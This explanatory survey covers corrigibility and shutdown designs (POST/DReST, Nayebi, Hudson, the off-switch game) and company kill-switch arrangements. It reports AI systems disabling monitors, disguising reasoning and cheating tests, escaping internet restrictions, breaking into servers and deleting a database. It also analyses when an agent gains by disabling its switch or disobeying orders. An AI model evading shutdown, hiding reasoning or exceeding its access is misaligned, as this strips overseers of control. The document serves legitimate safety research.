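The coin is worth *c*, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a game of the length it has chosen. The current game is number *i* in the series, there are *k* possible lengths, and *N* earlier games had the length the agent has now chosen. Thornley and colleagues set λ at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and three of the first four games were long. In the fifth game, the exponent is 3 − 2 = 1 for a long game and 1 − 2 = −1 for a short one. This multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9 if it chooses a long game and by about 1.11 if it chooses a short one.

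This rewards the agent for varying the length of its games, but it cannot tell the games apart or remember which lengths it chose, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in that time. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward does this.

They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices, where *p* is the probability of each length:

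neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 1 if it chooses each half the time. A separate usefulness score is the share of coins the agent collects out of those within reach in a game of the chosen length.

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a game lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. The divisor *m* did not have to be exact. When the researchers left it out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even if one length offered ten times as much as the other.

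These agents were little more than lookup tables. Cullen and colleagues then turned to neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, against 0 for ordinary agents, and to the researchers' surprise they were also 11% to 18% more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

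They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that offered a choice between a short run and a long one. They then posed 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which, unlike in training, the length of the run was uncertain. Qwen's average probability of giving something up to influence the shutdown was 0.62 before training and 0.30 after. Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

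This is good evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of question, but a neutral agent would have scored 0. Llama also learned too broad a lesson, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved the result at every length. Both models were choosing between lettered answers about an imaginary run, with no real task to finish or process to protect.

### What neutrality costs

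Thorstad objects that POST makes an agent safer by making it worse at its work, a loss that researchers call a safety tax. He describes a grid on which the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent does so only half the time. If it can reach one coin in the two-step games, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the DReST agent would average 50.5. The DReST agent would still get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each game only with others of the same length.

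Thorstad likens this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you will be better off having kept your money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Likewise, a DReST agent does as well as it can at each trajectory length but ignores its ability to choose a better length.

He is right about the score. In Thornley and colleagues' main example, an ordinary agent collects the coin worth 3 nearly every time, while a DReST agent collects 3 in half its games and 2 in the rest. The usefulness scores of 0.94 and 0.90 barely reflect this loss of about a sixth. When Thornley and colleagues call the "shutdownability tax" small, they mean that DReST agents need hardly any more training than ordinary ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness, and they have not yet tested how much neutral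 agents achieve when a longer run would be better.

Part of this loss is intended, however, because an agent that extends its run whenever more time would help is deciding for itself when to stop. An operator who wants a longer run can usually arrange one, and the agent will then use the time well. The loss is harder to avoid when an agent has to look after itself, for example by making a detour to recharge its battery. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about that.

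Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that POST also falls short on safety. A neutral agent ignores how likely each run length is. If someone orders a shutdown that has a tiny chance of failing, the agent gives the run in which it survives as much weight as if survival were guaranteed. A neutral agent also won't repair a broken off switch, because it won't spend effort to make an early end more or less likely. POST therefore aims at the first three requirements and meets the fifth with a trade-off. A neutral agent that copies itself produces another neutral agent, but POST doesn't require it to make the other agents it builds obey a stop order.

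### Putting obedience before the task

One could instead try to make disobedience so bad that no gain would ever justify it, but an ordinary utility scale cannot express such a ban. Suppose an agent values obeying and finishing its task at 10, obeying and abandoning it at 2, and disobeying at −1,000,000. Rather than abandon the task, the agent will still accept a risk of disobedience below about 1 in 125,000 if the outcome is otherwise worth 10. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

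An absolute ban on disobedience requires the agent to compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. But such an agent might never get to the task, because it could always spend more effort on making disobedience slightly less likely.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes close to a ranking with finite numbers. At each turn, the agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five scores:

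*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅

- *U*₁, deference, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- *U*₂, switch access, falls by up to 1 if the agent changes whether the off-switch works.
- *U*₃, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true and −1 if not.
- *U*₄, caution, falls by up to 1 if the agent's action has effects that close off other options.
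- *U*₅ is the value of the task, which must lie between −*B* and *B*.

The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, with gaps wide enough that the lower scores can never outweigh deference. If *B* is 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough in the simplest case. Waiting then scores 86 points more on deference than acting at once. Truthfulness can make a difference of at most 44 points, caution 21 and the task 20, for a total of 85, so the agent waits whatever the task is worth.

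Nayebi's design restrains the agent only if the designers can cap what any task is worth to it. If a task could be worth 100 instead of 10, it could make a difference of 200 points, and the same weights would no longer be enough. A simple dislike of tampering fails in this way when a task offers an unusually large reward.

Nayebi also proved that no single reward added up over time can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can tamper with its own reward and the reward function mistakenly gives some disasters a positive score. Nayebi's five scores also add up to one number, so their advantage over a single reward comes mainly from what they measure. Deference and a working switch count in their own right, and in the 2026 version the agent also loses points for changing its own values.

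Nayebi proved that, in a single turn, the agent meets every requirement except the one on successors. A further theorem extends the result to long runs in which the agent creates other agents. If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, the chance of a failure in a single turn is at most proportional to the errors, and wider gaps between the weights make it smaller. If an attacker has modified the agent, no general method can determine whether it will ever disobey; this can be checked only over a limited number of steps.

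As written, the switch-access score also discourages an agent from mending a broken switch, because it penalizes any change in whether the switch works, not only changes that break it.

The practical drawback is that an agent of this kind keeps stopping to wait for approval. It would have asked somebody at PocketOS before it deleted the database, but it would also have asked before every other step, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

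### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson's method converts almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, Hudson's term for shutdown and other changes. This is difficult because simple rewards and penalties distort the agent's behavior. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it makes a detour to the button. If they reward it for accepting them, it keeps returning to the tile to trigger more.

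Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost, which removes the reason for a detour. The agent then receives a new reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a* with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates

*Q* is the total future reward that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action *a* and refused any update. The agent receives this amount even when it accepts. The small bonus δ makes accepting slightly better than refusing. If δ is 0.1, the agent from the earlier example faces these choices:

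| What the agent does | Value under its original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and refuses a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the switch alone and accepts a stop | 6 | 10.1 |
| Blocks the switch and would refuse a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks the switch and would accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best to refuse under the original goal, but to leave the switch alone and accept under the new one. It also cares only about the reward for its current action, which it receives as soon as it chooses the action and before it carries it out. It therefore has no reason to care whether its goal changes later, and interfering with the reward afterwards would be too late to help.

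According to Hudson, the method meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, and an extension covers successors by penalizing any action that creates an agent that would resist updates. This assumes the designers can list those actions. As long as nobody requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would under its original goal, so it avoids the loss of performance that Thorstad objects to in POST.

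Like utility indifference, though, the method gives the agent no reason to use resources to repair the channel through which a stop would arrive, because the agent plans as though it would refuse every stop. The agent also has no reason to avoid a plan that is dangerous only if someone interrupts it, unless its original goal already counts such plans as bad. Hudson also notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so has no downside for it, so designers should make sure that interfering with the channel always has one.

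Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass, but 1% of the time when they had the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell with the transformed goal, from 17% to 0.1%.

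The models cheated about 90% of the time under either goal, and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. This is the intended result, since the transformation changes whether an agent accepts being stopped and leaves the rest of its goal alone. But the experiment shows only that models can follow a description of such a goal. Hudson expects training on the new reward to instil the goal more firmly, but has so far tried this only on small grids.

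### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal, so that it has no reason to resist being turned off. Gunter and colleagues discuss an earlier model of such an agent, which shuts itself down at the first opportunity, and consider it fairly safe but not very useful. The agent must therefore need something from people before it can shut down, so that it has a reason to do useful work first.

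Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages. Developers might be able to train such an agent with ordinary rewards, because a shutdown is easy to recognize. The agent would avoid some of the dangerous intermediate goals that come with a wish to keep running. It would also act as a tripwire. If it became able to get around its controls and reach the switch, it would probably turn itself off, which would alert its developers to the new ability.

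This design deliberately breaks the third requirement, so the agent might do harm to get itself switched off, a danger Soares and colleagues had warned of. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Thornley and colleagues still count it against the design. They add that the agent might try to prevent anyone from ever turning it back on, which could do serious damage.

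The natural response to a dangerous agent is to shut it down, which is also what this agent wants. If its operator shuts it down whenever it misbehaves, it can reach its goal faster by misbehaving than by working. If the operator refuses, a dangerous agent keeps running. The design may still be reasonable for an agent that can do little harm before someone halts it, but a more capable agent would have more ways to force the operator to shut it down.

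### Whose stop counts

Most of these designs treat a stop the same way whoever orders it. An indifferent agent receives its 8 points whoever presses the button, and a POST agent has no preference about how long it runs, whoever stops it. An operator can therefore depend on them in an emergency, but they obey a thief or a saboteur just as readily. A shutdown-seeking agent demands the most from the person at the switch, who must withhold shutdown until the work is done and not give in to threats.

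Nayebi makes the assumption about the person explicit. The agent does no harm on average if a shutdown does no harm on average and the person is vigilant, which means always refusing an action that seems worse than a shutdown given the available information. Without these conditions, the agent may defer perfectly and still do more harm than good, because the person approves harmful actions. Nayebi proved that an agent can be obedient without being beneficial, or the reverse.

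Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to accept interruptions only in the ways its designers specified, such as a digitally signed message. Hudson's agents likewise accept updates only through designated channels. In one of Hudson's grid experiments, the agent passed both designated and undesignated shutdown tiles. Hudson counted a run as correct only if the agent accepted a stop from the designated tile and disabled the other.

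An agent that passes this test resists shutdown when the order comes from outside the designated channels. Whoever designates those channels therefore decides whose orders the agent will obey and whose it will work against. Hudson warns that whoever holds this power could turn an agent that benefits society towards narrow private interests, and suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to control who may send updates and which updates they may send.

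## Agents that accept shutdown because they are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Unlike an indifferent agent, it takes into account why the person wants it to stop. If the person switches it off, its plan was probably bad, so stopping serves its goal better than continuing. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2025), quotes Russell as calling the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". Russell regards the mathematical version of the uncertain agent as an important step towards provably beneficial AI.

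### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, describe a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the person. This yields *U*.
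- Switch itself off. This yields 0.
- Tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person either lets it act, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's payoff is whatever the person gets. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person never makes a mistake:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

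Waiting is best because the person blocks the action when it is bad and allows it when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always does this, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The robot must treat the person's decision as evidence of the action's value. If lightning had a 40% chance of cutting the robot's power while it waited, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and the robot would do better to act at once. Designers usually ignore an agent's uncertainty about its goal, because an agent that can't learn more about the goal behaves as it would if it knew the average value for certain. An off switch held by someone who knows the true value lets the agent learn more.

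The robot in the example also has a reason to keep its switch working. It expects 6 points with a working switch and 2 without, so it would give up to 4 points to repair a broken switch. Indifferent agents and neutral agents have no such reason. Even *The Veto Variable*, which argues that people's power to intervene is a disadvantage to any agent with a settled goal, makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their goal and meet the conditions of the off-switch game.

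### How confidence and human error weaken deference

Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot acts |
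|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less from waiting for the person's decision, but waiting never becomes the worse choice if the person makes no mistakes. The robot in this example waits for a fallible person only while that person is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is certain of the answer will wait only for someone who never errs.

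Higher stakes make the robot more willing to wait. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that was 95% confident would get 4.5 on average by acting, and it would wait for anyone who erred less than about 34% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action worth *U* is

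π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and a larger β means poorer judgment. If β is 5, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but one worth 50 only about once in 22,000 times. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

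The term π′ measures how sharply the person's decision responds to the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive. It is therefore most willing to wait when it is very uncertain and the person's choices closely follow the action's value.

Some people have poor judgment even when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

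Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer to people but makes it less useful, because it gets worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. An overconfident agent, by their account, will be hard to correct.

### Whether a robot should obey an imperfect person

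In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if that means disobeying an order. The researchers compared this robot with one that follows every order.

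"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. Otherwise, it serves the person better by sometimes disobeying, and the long-run benefit is larger when the person's judgment is worse. The robot becomes less obedient as it learns what the person wants, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway, so orders no longer restrain it.

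Disobeying an order helps the person only if the robot's model of human values is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. A household robot whose model covered speed and cost but not privacy might treat an order to stay out of the bedroom as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than the robot that followed every order.

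Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model of what the person wants can explain them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others. But ten routine orders would be unlikely to expose a gap that matters only in an emergency. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

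### When the agent knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent may avoid the switch even when the person is perfectly rational and both have exactly the same goal.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and it knows which, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

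| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would yield −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it would yield +2 on average. With these choices, half of all cases yield 0 and the other half yield 2, for an average of 1.

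The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. When the assistant asks, the person then knows it has the newer code, and can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In one case in four, the assistant runs code that fails, and the person has no chance to stop it.

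An assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer, but Garber and colleagues found that smaller improvements in what the two can know or communicate may make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited when the person knew only the first digit of the version number. When the person knew the full number, the best arrangement was for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. They also constructed games in which giving the assistant one more message to send changed it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

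In these games, bypassing the switch benefits the person on average. Garber and colleagues argue that it may still be a problem because the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, including things that would make them want to keep control. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice, but the example shows that a shared goal and a rational person don't guarantee deference.

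### Neth's case against the guarantee

Neth argues that the theorem relies on assumptions that real agents may not meet, and that deference is fragile even when both sides have access to the same facts. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. It thinks that any value to her between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is sure to be right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth

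0.9 × 45 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 5 × *e* = 40.5 − 41*e*

The assistant therefore stops asking once the error rate passes about 1.2%. The limit is this low because a booking she dislikes would lose her only 5 points on average, while wrongly refusing one she likes would lose her 45.

The assistant might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Designers could try to make agents ignore these possibilities, but Neth points out that an agent with false beliefs about human psychology would do badly at many tasks.

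Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth objects that deferring is more than gathering information, because the assistant also commits to doing what Alice says. With an error rate of 2%, it would lose nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

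Some agents may not want the information. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, although designers might want such caution for other reasons. An agent that is unsure whether it will update correctly may also have reason to refuse free information. Neth expects advanced agents to have such doubts, because exact updating takes too much computation in complex cases and any physical system can malfunction.

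Neth accepts that ignoring Alice, who may be mistaken, can be reasonable if the agent's initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But Russell's approach was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, and writing down the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. If those beliefs are strange, the agent may confidently carry out an irreversible plan. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

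This is a strong objection to the claim that the agent will always defer, but a weaker one to the general approach. An agent that gives real weight to the possibility of a disaster will tolerate many human errors before it stops deferring. The approach still relies on getting the agent's initial beliefs right, because they determine how much weight it gives to disasters.

### Learning the answer without asking

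Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of another limitation. In their game, the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the action is worth from that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the person in the first example errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The robot could instead disable the switch, read the person's old messages and work out the answer with an error rate of 2%. That is worth 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, so disabling the switch is better unless doing so reduces that value by more than 0.8. The robot is still uncertain and still wants what the person wants, but it no longer needs the person to tell it what that is. More capable agents are likely to have more ways of learning about people, so the incentive to disable the switch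 could grow with their abilities.

As Garber and colleagues note, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game also require that the robot lose nothing by asking. A robot that is 95% confident gains only half a point by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes, so it would act alone if the delay lost it more than half a point.

### Deferring without uncertainty about preferences

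In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) leave a trained agent as it is and add a layer of control on top. At each step, the agent chooses either to "play", which means carrying out its next action, or to "ask". At the same time, a person chooses either to "trust" the agent or to "oversee" it. The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. This design doesn't require the agent to be unsure of anyone's preferences, and neither does Nayebi's, which puts deference ahead of the task.

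Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose by it. This requires two conditions:

- When either player changes its own behavior, its gain or loss equals the change in a single quantity that both players share.
- Apart from that shared quantity, the person does not benefit from being asked more often.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then true by definition. In one experiment, both players lost 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 points when the agent asked, and another 0.1 when the person oversaw. Asking and overseeing together therefore lost each player 0.2 points, so if only the next step is considered, they are worthwhile when they prevent an unsafe action that has more than a 0.4% chance of happening.

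The experiment took place on a grid where the agent's usual route ran through patches of lava added after its initial training. As the two players learned, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and each player intervened on about 28% of steps. In a second experiment, language models worked through simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky decision points but only 3.9% of safe ones. Another language model, trained alongside the agent, played the part of the person, but a human supervisor might be slower or stop paying attention.

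This approach also needs someone to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, much as Russell's needs suitable initial beliefs. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the person's loss when the agent stops asking is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, as on the grid, the limit is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

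Overman and Bayati deliberately give the person no way to override an agent that chooses to play, to represent settings where stepping in is impractical or impossible, as it was during the nine seconds at PocketOS. Their method may teach an agent when to ask permission, but it does not help anyone stop an agent that hasn't asked.

### One person at the switch

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and one human whose interests define the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this human could represent the whole human race. They leave the effects of adding a second person to future work. Overman and Bayati also study only two players, though they expect their approach to extend to more.

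The people who can stop an agent are often not the people it is supposed to benefit. *The Veto Variable* points out that operators, laboratories and regulators are a tiny part of the population whose welfare an agent might serve, and that they may intervene for reasons of their own, such as legal liability or competition. An agent serving the whole population would treat such a stop as a mistake. If it were 95% sure its actions were good, with the same stakes as in the first example, it would stop deferring once these people blocked more than about 5% of good actions for their own reasons.

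The robot in the game defers because the person knows what the action is worth, not because the person has a right to stop it. It would therefore have reason to obey a well-informed stranger and to ignore an authorized operator whose judgment it distrusted. If a company wanted an agent to keep running and its customers wanted it off, the agent could learn from their orders what each side wanted. But the model has no rule for weighing one side's interests against the other's or for deciding who rightfully controls the switch.

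## The case for leaving the switch with the company that runs the system

The off-switch game assumes that the right person is already at the switch. For the most capable AI systems, the person at the switch is usually an employee of the company that runs them. As Perez points out, Congress has enacted no general power to stop an AI system, although a member introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Companies hold the switch because they control the servers, and there are good reasons to leave it with them.

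### Seeing the problem first

A company can watch a model from the first day of training, when outsiders may not know it exists. The company can read the model's written reasoning, record its commands and inspect the activity inside the network. METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that agents might sabotage research or copy themselves off the company's machines during training or internal use, and that testing before release would not catch this. METR was criticizing companies that develop models in secret, but as long as a model stays secret, only the company that runs it can stop it.

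A company can also halt one job and leave the rest running, whereas the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two models away from every user. The order was slower than a company acting on its own evidence, which doesn't have to wait for the government. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company is also more likely than the government to know what a halt would interrupt, such as a half-finished transfer of records.

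All of this strongly supports giving the company the ability to stop a system immediately, but it is a weaker argument for letting the company alone decide when to do so, because someone with different interests might read the same evidence differently.

### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI has published a lot about its own arrangements since July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out a rule for serious alerts. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause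 the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, because wrongly continuing could let an agent into someone else's network, while an unnecessary pause loses some computing time. The three teams decide, but OpenAI does not say who settles a disagreement among them or whether a senior manager could order the run to continue.

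In September a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run continued until someone stopped it manually, two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, stopping the run took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

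NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this led to confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff who were counting on an automatic halt may have concluded, when none came, that the run did not need to stop. The company had its evidence within 18 minutes but had not decided who should order the stop.

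On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal for severe alerts to page the person on call and automatically pause the training run before it could do harm. People would then decide whether to restart the run, rather than whether to stop it.

The guidelines also call for senior approval before a training run starts. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, names the approvers as OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, and would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. All three approvers would have to agree before a run could start, but a single severe alert could stop it.

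### Cutting off a model's output

An automatic pause needs a mechanism that works even when the software running an experiment is faulty. On November 9 OpenAI announced one, a central service that covers all its research computing. As Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains, it works in four steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job obtains an identification number from the service.
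2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with the service whether the job may continue.
4. If the service has recorded the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a job's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision to stop it. This delay occurs because the engines store permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

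The agent never receives a stop request that it could ignore or question, so the method does not depend on the agent's preferences, unlike the designs of Thornley or Hudson. An agent could still defeat it by tampering with the service or by running on a machine outside it. To guard against tampering, OpenAI has the engines refuse every request if the service fails or is switched off, until it is working again. Disabling the service therefore halts the research instead of freeing the agent. To guard against agents running outside the service, OpenAI continually searches for engines that anyone has started without it.

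Another AI model monitors the one in training and can order a halt if it judges a problem serious enough. Researchers can order one too, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Neither Diario TI nor Raj reports who can overrule the monitor or let a stopped job resume.

The 35 seconds begin only when the service receives an order. In September most of the delay came earlier, while people were deciding, and a faster mechanism would not have shortened it. At PocketOS the agent finished its deletions in nine seconds, so even a 35-second shutdown would have been too slow. CIOL adds that the rest of a job may keep running after its model has stopped responding. A program that the agent had already launched could therefore continue without the model. The service also covers only research. OpenAI says that it can already withdraw its public models quickly,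 but Diario TI notes that it gives no times.

### Pausing a whole program

OpenAI has also stopped entire lines of work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined each job before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. One reason was a finding on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks.

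The escape on September 20 led to another pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership makes the final decision in such cases, after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. By November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That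 committee is the only body mentioned above management, and it belongs to the same organization. OpenAI therefore judged for itself both that it should stop and that it was safe to start again.

### Who writes the shutdown condition

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as one of the features these frameworks share, a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has safeguards ready. This condition depends on what a model can do, so it gives no direct guidance to an engineer whose agent is misbehaving. Perez found that none of the companies' frameworks provides for stopping a model that is already running.

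The three best-known frameworks differ in how close they have come:

- **Anthropic.** The October 2024 version of its policy included a commitment to withdraw a released model, and replace it with a less capable one, if the company could not protect it adequately. The trigger was a missing safeguard and not the model's conduct.
- **Google DeepMind.** Its September 2025 version added the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. That identifies the danger but is not a procedure for a halt.
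- **OpenAI.** The 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for those at "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, defines loss of control partly as the inability to shut a model down. Its passage on incidents promises that response teams will "take action to mitigate and contain" them, without specifying who may halt a running model or on what evidence.

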